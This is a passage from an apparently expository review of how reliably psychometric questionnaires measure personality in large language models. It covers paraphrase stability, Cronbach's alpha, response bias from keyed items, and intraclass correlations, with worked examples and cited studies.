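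The adapted questionnaires produced about as much spread as the originals, so odd questions about human feelings can't fully explain it. Answers varied less when models were told to play a Buddhist monk or a teacher than when they answered as the default assistant. According to the abstract, answers from "misaligned" personas varied more, but the appendix shows a significant increase only for a persona based on schizophrenia, not for the antisocial one.

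Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. But they didn't compare architectures, and they found that answers vary less in larger models.

### A more favourable result from 2,500 settings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, using the same 44-item BFI, also at temperature 0. They combined five sets of instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label (such as letters or Roman numerals) and two directions of the scale, for a total of 2,500 settings per model. They later revised the paper to add newer models.

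GPT-3.5 Turbo's five trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for people. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence of satisfactory reliability.

The human figures measure how much people differ from one another, so a single individual's answers should easily vary less. Yet the appendix gives GPT-4 Turbo standard deviations of 0.72 to 0.87, larger than the human figures for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The appendix values for GPT-3.5 Turbo are 0.38 to 0.44, slightly higher than those in the main text.

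About 3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's results were outliers. Nearly all came from Arabic or Chinese prompts with numbered answers in which 1 meant strong agreement, probably because the model misread the scale.

Huang and colleagues also tested question order in 100 of the settings and found no significant differences in average score between the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random shuffles. This is compatible with PERSIST, because shuffling can change many individual answers without changing the average over shuffles.

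### How both results can hold

The two studies report spread at different levels. PERSIST's figure of 0.3 is for a single question, whereas Huang and colleagues' 0.3 to 0.4 is for a trait score, the average of eight to ten questions. If each question has standard deviation s and the errors of any two questions have correlation r, the average of k questions has standard deviation

s × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

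With s = 0.3 and nine questions, this is 0.10 if the errors are independent, 0.22 if r = 0.5, and 0.30 if all the answers rise and fall together. The large models in the pessimistic study may therefore have steadier trait scores than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the optimistic study by Huang and colleagues, though Huang and colleagues made more drastic changes, including translation.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) shows how much averaging can help. When models saw an identical item twice, their two answers matched only 70.5% of the time. But average answers to the 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires correlated at 0.915 across 50 models.

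The studies also use different benchmarks. Tosato and colleagues compare the spread in a model's scores with zero, and Huang and colleagues compare it with the differences between people. A user choosing between models needs to compare it with the differences between models, which can be calculated from Huang and colleagues' published figures. For neuroticism, the variance between their four models' averages is 0.171, and the average variance within a model is 0.375. If a researcher tested each model once, in a randomly chosen setting, the reliability would be 0.171/(0.171 + 0.375) = 0.31. This is the highest reliability of the five traits. The lowest is 0.03, for agreeableness.

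The figures suggest that a single score from one arbitrary prompt could barely tell these models apart, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied less than people's scores differ from one another. This estimate again rests on only four models, and using the same setting for all of them would make them easier to tell apart if it shifted their scores in the same direction.

Newer models may give more stable answers. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, then repeated them with differently worded instructions. Answers from GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed relatively little, while those from other models changed more, sometimes in only one language. The researchers used the first wording in April and the second in June, so changes to the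 models may have contributed.

Differences between the models also carried over fairly well from English to Chinese. A program trained on the English answers identified which model had given the Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, against 11% by chance. It used both the ratings and the pattern of unanswered items.

### What makes a paraphrase fair

All of this evidence depends on the rewordings keeping the meaning, because a changed answer may be correct if the meaning changed. "I often worry" is a stronger claim than "I worry about things", so a model that rates it lower is being consistent. The adapted BFI in PERSIST shows how easily rewording can change the trait an item measures. The neuroticism item "Can be tense" became "Can be rigid", which sounds more like a lack of openness. Tosato and colleagues present these items as adaptations and keep them apart from the 100 paraphrases,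 but a less careful study could count the difference in answers as instability.

Huang and colleagues' results contain a probable example. One of their five versions of the questionnaire items raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's extraversion score by 0.26 compared with the other four, and another lowered it by 0.29. The two versions therefore differ by 0.44, averaged over 500 settings each. A shift that persists across so many instructions, languages and labels is systematic. Either the model responds to superficial features of the wording, or the two versions describe slightly different kinds of extraversion. Huang and colleagues caution that rewording may damage a questionnaire's validity.

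In both studies, the researchers checked the paraphrases by reading them. A stronger check is to ask people both versions of each question. If their answers shift in the same way as the model's, the new wording has probably changed the question's meaning.

The source of the paraphrases matters too. Tosato and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to write theirs, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. Each study also tested the model that wrote its paraphrases. A model's own phrasing may suit it better than it suits other models, so using several models or people to write the paraphrases is safer.

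Researchers should choose the set of paraphrases before they see any answers, since discarding the ones that flip an answer would guarantee a stable result. They should also give every model the same set and report rewordings separately from translations, relabelled options and reversed scales. In Huang and colleagues' data, reversing the scale moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's conscientiousness score by 0.16 with no change to the wording of the items.

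## Do answers to related questions agree with each other?

Internal consistency is the extent to which a model's answers to different items for the same trait agree. It matters because a trait score averages those answers. A model might rate "I worry about things" 4 and "I get stressed out easily" 1 on every run, giving an average of 2.5 that doesn't describe either answer. Repeating or rewording a question tests only one item at a time, so it doesn't measure whether different items agree.

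Psychologists often report internal consistency, partly because respondents need to take the questionnaire only once. They treat each item as a small test of the trait and check whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The calculation therefore needs a group of respondents, and with language models the result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a respondent.

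### Cronbach's alpha and its relatives

The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ var(item) / var(total))

Here k is the number of items, var(item) is the variance of the answers to one item across respondents, and var(total) is the variance of the respondents' total scores. The researcher recodes reverse-keyed items first. In this invented example, four models answer three items about caution.

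| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Model D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.00 |

The item variances add up to 2.00 and the totals have a variance of 5.00, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.90. If the items were unrelated, the totals would have a variance of 2.00 and alpha would be 0. The totals vary more than that because a model that scores high on one item tends to score high on the others. Three identical columns would give an alpha of 1.

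If all the items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation with one another, r. This is the standardised form:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give 6.1/6.49 = 0.94.

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items agree no better with each other. With an average correlation of 0.10 between items, alpha is 0.53 for ten items and 0.87 for 60. The IPIP-NEO, the 300-item personality questionnaire that several of these studies use, has 60 items per trait, so its alpha can be high even when any two answers about the same trait agree very weakly.

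An older method, split-half reliability, divides the items into two halves and correlates the two half-scores. Shorter tests are noisier, so the Spearman-Brown formula corrects this correlation upwards to estimate the reliability of the full test:

full-length reliability = 2r(half) / (1 + r(half))

If the ten items above all correlate equally, two halves of five items correlate at 0.887, and the correction gives 1.773/1.887 = 0.94, the same as alpha. Real items don't all correlate equally, so the result depends on which of the 126 possible splits the researcher picks. Alpha removes that choice because it is in effect an average over all the splits. McDonald's omega, a third statistic, allows some items to reflect the trait more strongly than others, and estimates how much of the variance in total scores comes from what the items have in common.

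Alpha estimates reliability only if the errors on different items are independent. If something other than the trait pushes all of a respondent's answers in the same direction, the formula counts that as agreement too.

### One model, 1,250 sets of answers

The best-known evidence that a model's answers to related questions agree comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, all of which are now old.

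To get a group of respondents out of one model, the researchers varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person with one of 50 short biographies, taken from a collection of written dialogues. Combining these with five ways of introducing the statement and five wordings of the answer scale gave 1,250 combinations. Every model answered 419 items under each combination, with each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The items included the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

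The table gives the lowest and highest alpha among the five IPIP-NEO traits for some of the models. A base model has not had the post-training that makes a model follow instructions.

| Model | Type | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.96 |
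| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Among instruction-tuned models of the same family, the larger ones generally had higher alphas. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that some models give reliable personality measurements under specific prompts.

All the variance in these calculations comes from differences between prompts given to a single model. Several biographies state a personality trait ("I'm usually very shy"), and others suggest one. The answers are "reliable" (alpha is high) in the sense that a biography that raises GPT-4o's answer to one extraversion item tends to raise its answers to the others. GPT-4o answers consistently with the persona it is given, which is useful to know for anyone deploying it under one. But alpha doesn't show how extraverted the model is by default, or whether it has a default at all.

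A model with a perfectly stable character would fail this test. If no biography changed its answers, it would answer each item the same way all 1,250 times, the variances would be zero, and alpha would be 0/0. One PaLM variant's answers to two items never changed across prompts, so Serapio-García and colleagues had to remove those items before they could calculate the coefficients.

The meaning of alpha changes in the same way with every choice of respondent:

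| Each respondent is | Scores differ because of | A high alpha means that |
|---|---|---|
| A different model in its default state | Differences between models | Models that score high on one item score high on the others |
| One model playing a different persona | The personas | The model applies a persona across items |
| One model in a new run | Sampling noise | Random deviations within a run go in the same direction |

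The third design is the most misleading. If the researcher asks each item in a fresh conversation, the random deviations on different items are independent, so alpha will be close to zero however stable the model is. If the items share a conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context and its later answers may stay consistent with them, which raises alpha without making the model more stable between runs.

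The 1,250 sets of answers also provide less evidence than 1,250 independent sets would, because they come from 50 biographies repeated 25 times each. Serapio-García and colleagues say that the repeated biographies don't provide enough random variation for a conventional factor analysis, a technique for finding the dimensions underlying a set of answers.

The paper also tests whether the questionnaires can tell different traits apart. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.42 for different traits. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, the figures were 0.82 and 0.54. Some of the agreement between items may therefore come from a general impression of the persona as a good or bad person, which affects the scores for every trait.

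### Separating the trait from the response bias

Meyer and colleagues used the first design in the table. Their 56 models each answered the IPIP-NEO once in the default state, and they compared the results with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. Their model of an answer adds response bias to the classical true score and error:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

In this formula, x is the answer before any recoding, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias and ε is noise. Here k is the item's keying (+1 for forward-keyed, −1 for reverse-keyed), not the number of items.

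Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The average answer to the forward-keyed items, F, is then θ + b, and the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, R, is 2m − θ + b. Raising the trait moves the two averages apart and raising the bias moves them together, so simple arithmetic recovers both:

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 to every item has F = R = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 + 0 = 3 and its bias estimate is 4 − 3 = 1. The table compares it with two other invented models on a neuroticism scale.

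| | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score from forward-keyed items only | Score from reverse-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Anxious, no bias | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Anxious, leans towards agreeing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The first model's trait estimate is 3 because the content of the items makes no difference to its answers, so the estimate doesn't mean that the model is "moderately anxious".

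The same logic works for a whole group. The correlation between F and R is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. When noise is negligible, bias accounts for a share of (1 + correlation)/2 of the combined variance from trait and bias.

| Trait | 56 models | Without the five that gave one answer throughout | 20,993 people |
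|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues put the share at 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. When the five models that gave the same answer to every item are excluded, the formula still gives about 78% to 87% for the remaining models.

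These percentages describe differences between models, so a small trait share doesn't by itself show that models lack traits. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to the differences. However, most of the trait estimates in this panel were near the midpoint of the scale, which is evidence against a strong trait common to all the models.

The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, whereas sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, should make models lean towards agreeing. A tendency to give answers that look good should raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism, and the method would count those changes as trait, not bias. Random noise doesn't fit either, because each model's bias was fairly consistent within one questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires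 and choice tasks.

### The same answers with a different key

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 instruments, which are scales or tasks that each measure one trait or part of a trait. Five were the IPIP-NEO traits, and the other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed. The equivalent of reverse keying in a choice task is to label the risky option "B" in some problems and "A" in others, so that a model that simply prefers "B" looks cautious on half of them.

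Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. Where all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Where the keying was balanced, the inter-item correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. People's answers still agreed on balanced instruments.

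The alpha formula shows why bias has this effect. Suppose the models in a group differ only in response bias, and their raw answers to any two of ten items correlate at 0.61. Recoding a reverse-keyed item changes its correlation with every forward-keyed item to −0.61.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation after recoding | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
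| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.74 |

The raw answers have the same correlations in every row. One or two reverse-keyed items are not enough, since a scale with one of them still has an alpha of 0.85 even though the trait had no effect on anyone's answers. Alpha has no lower limit, and a strongly negative value suggests that answers agree in the wrong direction.

This may explain an odd result among the base models in the persona study. For conscientiousness, PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 but an omega of 1.00 and a Guttman's lambda 6 of 0.93, which reflects how well the other items predict each item's answers. Its answers were therefore closely related, but not in the way expected from the scoring key. Serapio-García and colleagues described the answers as highly inconsistent, but response bias could produce the same combination of values.

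The −0.95 pattern persisted in several checks. Meyer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions, varying whether the model could see earlier items, whether it wrote an answer or they read its probabilities, and whether the scale ran in the usual direction. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Dropping the negated items from the IPIP-NEO analysis hardly changed the results, so trouble with negated sentences such as "I do not worry" doesn't explain the pattern.

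The instruments differ in breadth as well as keying. The IPIP-NEO traits are broad, with six facets each, and their keying is nearly balanced, while some of the forward-keyed risk scales cover a single narrow topic. Narrow scales tend to have higher inter-item correlations for both people and models, so part of the slope may come from breadth. Breadth could account for some of the human figure of −0.41, but it doesn't explain why agreement disappears on balanced scales for models but not for people.

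### How far the result reaches

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* bases the broad conclusion in its title on these results. The results are convincing for the models and instruments the paper covers, but several features of the design limit how far they apply to the assistants people use.

Most of the 56 models in the panel were small. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. The proprietary models had weaker bias than the open ones. Their bias was about the same as a typical individual's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about double on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. Among the open models, size alone had little relation to the amount of bias (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, none significant). Meyer and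 colleagues consider ten models too few for a separate analysis, so the 81% to 90% range is not an estimate for leading assistants.

They also compared the models with an "average person" and found a larger gap. This person's bias averaged 0.09 across instruments, compared with 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. That comparison favours people, though, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels out their opposing biases towards agreement and disagreement, whereas each model's bias was measured separately.

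Each model answered each item once, at temperature 0, which can make a bias look much larger than it is. Suppose an item doesn't apply to a model, and the model rates it 4 with probability 0.51 and 2 with probability 0.49, whichever way the item is keyed. At temperature 0 its answer is always 4, which gives an estimated bias of 1. At temperature 1 its average answer is 3.02, which gives a bias of 0.02. Meyer and colleagues think sampling is unlikely to change results as large as theirs, and the pattern also appeared in answer probabilities, which is some reassurance. Repeating the main analysis with sampled answers would show whether the results hold.

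Many items probably don't apply to language models, because the questionnaires were written for people. For example, "I like to go to parties" has no obvious answer for a language model. When the content of a question doesn't help the model choose an answer, the format may determine it. A questionnaire about things models do might therefore show less bias. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in the questionnaires or in the models.

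### When the answers cover too little of the scale

High alphas can also come from answers that are too uniform. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They used a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, which 263 employees had completed. Each model answered the survey as each of 100 of these employees, using profiles that gave details such as age, education and job.

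In 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, alpha was higher for the model's answers than for the people's, with a median difference of 0.05. The models' answers also covered less of the scale. For the median model, an item's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value on the work-performance questions and 0.47 times on the engagement questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the inflated alphas to this restricted range.

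That explanation is incomplete, because a narrower range doesn't raise alpha on its own. In people it usually lowers reliability, because the respondents are more alike. Alpha rises only if the variance specific to each item shrinks more than the variance the items share. In the invented figures below, all three models have half the standard deviation of the people.

| | Shared variance | Item-specific variance | Correlation between items | Alpha for ten items |
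|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Model, both shrink equally | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Model, item-specific part shrinks more | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Model, shared part shrinks more | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The audit's results look like the third row. People who are engaged at work still have reasons to answer some engagement questions differently from others, and the models seem to have reproduced too few of these differences. In the models' answers, an average of 67% of subscale pairs within a questionnaire were also too closely related to count as separate, against 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model reduces a detailed profile to one idea, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly.

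Response bias is a less likely cause here. For each of the 31 models checked, raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively across the profiles, as they should if the answers follow the items' content. The models' overall tendency to agree was only slightly stronger than people's.

The way answers are chosen can also remove item-specific variance. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained additions to two small open models so that they would answer as people with given scores on the five traits. They sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer would have removed variation that real questionnaires contain. If, for each persona, a model has the same answer probabilities on all ten items of a scale, taking the most likely answer gives ten identical answers per persona and an alpha of 1,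 as long as the answers differ between personas. Sampling makes the ten answers vary, which lowers alpha.

This also matters for the persona study, where Serapio-García and colleagues found the model's choice by ranking the answer options by probability. That method leaves out the sampling noise a user would see at an ordinary temperature. Leaving out that noise can't fully explain the Lithuanian results, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested a temperature of 0.7 wherever a model allowed it.

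### What alpha shows when the items are balanced

When a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a constant response bias can't produce a high alpha, because it pushes alpha below zero. A high alpha therefore shows that differences between respondents follow the items' content in the direction the key predicts.

The persona results meet this condition. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO's items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so GPT-4o's alphas of 0.95 to 0.97 can't come from a habit of choosing high numbers. This is compatible with the findings of Meyer and colleagues, because a model can apply "I'm usually very shy" consistently across 60 items even if the differences between models without a persona mostly reflect bias.

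The same check applies to questionnaires written for language models, such as the one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), which has reported alphas of at least 0.930. If rewriting items in the opposite direction is too much work, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of them. Nobody has tested this yet. It should expose a preference for high numbers, but probably not a preference for agreeing, because a model that tends to agree could still choose "agree" at the other end of the scale.

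Even a balanced scale with a high alpha may measure several things. Suppose a 60-item trait has six facets of ten items, and items correlate at 0.50 within a facet but only 0.05 between facets. Alpha is 0.89, but any two facet scores correlate at 0.09, so a respondent's score on one facet barely predicts its scores on the others. Balanced keying also doesn't correct for a tendency to give flattering answers. A model that always picks the most flattering answer will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm respondent would.

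A low alpha on a balanced scale is also ambiguous. If the models are nearly identical on the trait, the items have little shared variance, and alpha will be low even if each model's answers are consistent. In that case, or when there is only one model to assess, the researcher can directly compare the scores from the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A model that scores 4.1 for agreeableness on the forward-keyed items and 4.0 on the recoded reverse-keyed ones has given consistent answers. If the scores are 4.6 and 2.4, the overall score of 3.5 depends mainly on how many items of each kind the questionnaire contains.

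## What does the intraclass correlation say about a model?

The reliability of 0.93 calculated earlier for four models' neuroticism scores is the variance between the models divided by the total variance. Statisticians call this kind of ratio an intraclass correlation, or ICC. According to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, Ronald Fisher introduced it to study how closely siblings resemble each other. It is high when the differences between siblings are small compared with the differences between families. In a study of language models, the "targets" that are measured repeatedly can be models, questionnaire items or prompts, and the meaning of the ICC depends on which is chosen.

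### A worked table

Suppose four models complete a caution questionnaire under three wordings of the instructions.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Model D | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

With n targets (the rows) and k repeats (the columns), the simplest ICC needs two "mean squares", one for differences between rows and one for differences within them:

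MSB = k × Σ(row average − overall average)² / (n − 1) = 3 × 2.00/3 = 2.00

MSW = Σ(score − its row average)² / [n(k − 1)] = 2.32/8 = 0.29

One-way ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW) = 1.71/2.58 = 0.66

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain where the formula comes from in *Intraclass correlation*. MSW estimates the noise variance. MSB estimates the noise variance plus k times the variance of the true scores. It includes the noise variance because an average of k noisy scores still contains some noise. The estimated variance of the true scores is (2.00 − 0.29)/3 = 0.57, and the intraclass correlation is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.29) = 0.66.

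The one-way form treats the scores in a row as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one prompt. The columns here are not interchangeable, because the average rises by half a point with each wording. Two-way forms separate that shift from the remaining noise:

MSC = n × Σ(column average − overall average)² / (k − 1) = 4 × 0.50/2 = 1.00

MSE = what remains after removing row and column averages = 0.32/6 = 0.053

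Consistency ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) = 0.92

Absolute-agreement ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSC − MSE)) = 0.69

The consistency form ignores any shift that affects all models equally. It suits a buyer who wants the most cautious of the four models, because model D ranks first under every wording. The agreement form counts such a shift as error. It suits a company that only accepts models scoring at least 3.0, because B and C fail under the first wording but pass under the other two.

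Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three coefficients: one-way, agreement and consistency. If they nearly agree, systematic shifts between columns are probably negligible. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the researcher should report both and drop the one-way figure, because it then estimates neither. The ratio MSC/MSE tests for a shift. It should be about 1 if the wordings have no effect, and here it is 18.8.

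### Names, and single scores versus averages

Researchers use two sets of names for the forms of the intraclass correlation, one from Shrout and Fleiss (1979) and one from McGraw and Wong (1996). The last two columns give the values for the table above.

| Form | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | One score | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | 0.66 | 0.86 |
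| Two-way, absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Two-way, consistency | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Shrout and Fleiss described six forms of the intraclass correlation, and McGraw and Wong described ten. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* compares the two lists. The longer list also distinguishes between columns that are a random sample (a "random" model) and columns that are the only ones of interest (a "mixed" model). Liljequist and colleagues show that this distinction doesn't change the number calculated from a given table, although the choice between consistency and agreement does. For retests, *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* recommends agreement, which would detect a full-point drop in every model's score.

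For an average of k scores, the second number in the Shrout and Fleiss name becomes k. ICC(3,k) is the same as Cronbach's alpha with the columns as items. The Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for two halves of a test, extends to k scores:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging can raise the ICC considerably. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly properties such as colour apply to a word. One person's ratings had an ICC of only 0.40, but the average of eight people's had 0.84. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) averaged five runs to measure each model's baseline personality. If a single run had an ICC of 0.60, the Spearman-Brown formula would give 0.88 for the average of five.

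Someone who talks to a model once sees only one sample of its behaviour, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) draw the same distinction in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* They had three models repeatedly rate the emotions and other states of people in call-centre recordings, and only 31 of 213 measures met their reliability criteria. Some of the others were stable after averaging, so they could still help an analyst looking for patterns across many calls, but not a program that has to react to one caller.

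### Choosing the targets

When models are the targets, the ICC measures how well a score separates them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses it to check whether models keep their order across conditions. One of its behavioural measures, whether a model defers when uncertain, has an ICC of 1.00, but differences between models account for only 57% of the variance on a rank-based measure. Perhaps the ICC describes averages and the other figure describes single scores. An ICC of 1.00 doesn't always mean that every score repeats. A high ICC also doesn't show why the models differ, and the reason may be response bias, as Meyer and colleagues found.

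With items as targets and one model as the respondent, the ICC shows whether the model repeats its pattern of answers. If it strongly agrees with "I enjoy helping others" and strongly disagrees with "I enjoy hurting others" on every run, its ICC will be close to 1. Every other model that answers this way will also have an ICC close to 1, so the coefficient can't show whether the pattern is distinctive.

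When the prompts are the targets, a high ICC means that the answer depends mostly on the prompt. Suppose a model rates one item many times under each of many wordings of the prompt, and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Standard deviation of the true rating across wordings | ICC with wordings as targets |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90 |

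The model in the first row is more stable, since rewording the question hardly changes its answer, but it has the lower ICC. A high ICC is therefore not always good. At temperature 0 the noise almost disappears, so any wording that changes the answer pushes the ICC towards 1.

The ICC can be calculated for personas in the same way. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) collected each persona's answers three times and calculated a one-way ICC for each survey outcome. A value of 1 means the model gives the same answer every time it plays a given persona, and a value near 0 means personas differ no more than repeated calls with the same persona do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) applied the method to seven features of models' writing. The average ICC was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, so most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's style was noise. A high ICC is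 good for a company that wants distinct fictional characters, but it doesn't measure how the model writes without a persona.

The targets can be people outside the study. Krzemińska and colleagues describe an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures ten times, with ICCs of 0.95 to 0.98. ChatGPT-4's ratings of these people were very repeatable, but these ICCs don't measure the stability of its own personality.

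### Steady models with a low ICC

Whatever the targets are, the ICC depends on how much they differ. Suppose the caution scores in four groups of models all have sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Standard deviation of noise | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00/1.04 = 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25/0.29 = 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04/0.08 = 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 |

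Every model in the table is equally steady. In the last row the models are so alike that noise of 0.2 is enough to change their order, so the ICC is low. If post-training makes all assistants similarly cautious, their ICC for caution will fall even if each becomes steadier. The same ambiguity arises when the targets are tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low ICC can then mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks are too similar in difficulty.

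Psychologists encountered this problem with laboratory tasks. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) had students complete seven well-known tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In one, the flanker task, a person reports which way an arrow points while ignoring the symbols around it. People respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and the size of this delay is a common measure of self-control.

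| First flanker study | ICC | Typical error in one person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, arrows all pointing the same way | 0.74 | 24 ms |
| Delay caused by conflicting arrows | 0.40 | 15 ms |

The delay has a smaller error than the overall reaction time, but its ICC is also lower because people differ much less in the delay. The published figures imply a standard deviation between people of at least 12 ms for the delay and at least 40 ms for the reaction time.

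A good experimental effect is often a poor way to tell people apart. An experimenter wants an effect that nearly everyone shows to a similar degree, because differences between people make an average effect harder to detect. But an ICC depends on those differences. In another of the tasks, participants saw a large letter made of small ones and had to name one or the other. They responded faster to the large letter, and this effect was highly robust and similar in size in both sessions, yet its ICC was 0.

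Researchers who want to know whether one model is steady therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on the others in the sample.

### The standard error of measurement

The usual remedy is to report the standard error of measurement (SEM) beside the ICC. The SEM is the square root of the error variance:

SEM = √(error variance) = SD of observed scores × √(1 − ICC)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 0.2 in every row of the table of equally steady models. If the errors are roughly normal, about 68% of scores fall within one SEM of the true score and about 95% within 1.96 SEMs.

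The difference between two scores includes the error in each, so its standard error is √2 times the standard error of measurement (SEM). With an SEM of 0.2, a model's score has to change by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.2 = 0.55 points between two single runs before sampling noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging k independent runs on each occasion divides that threshold by √k.

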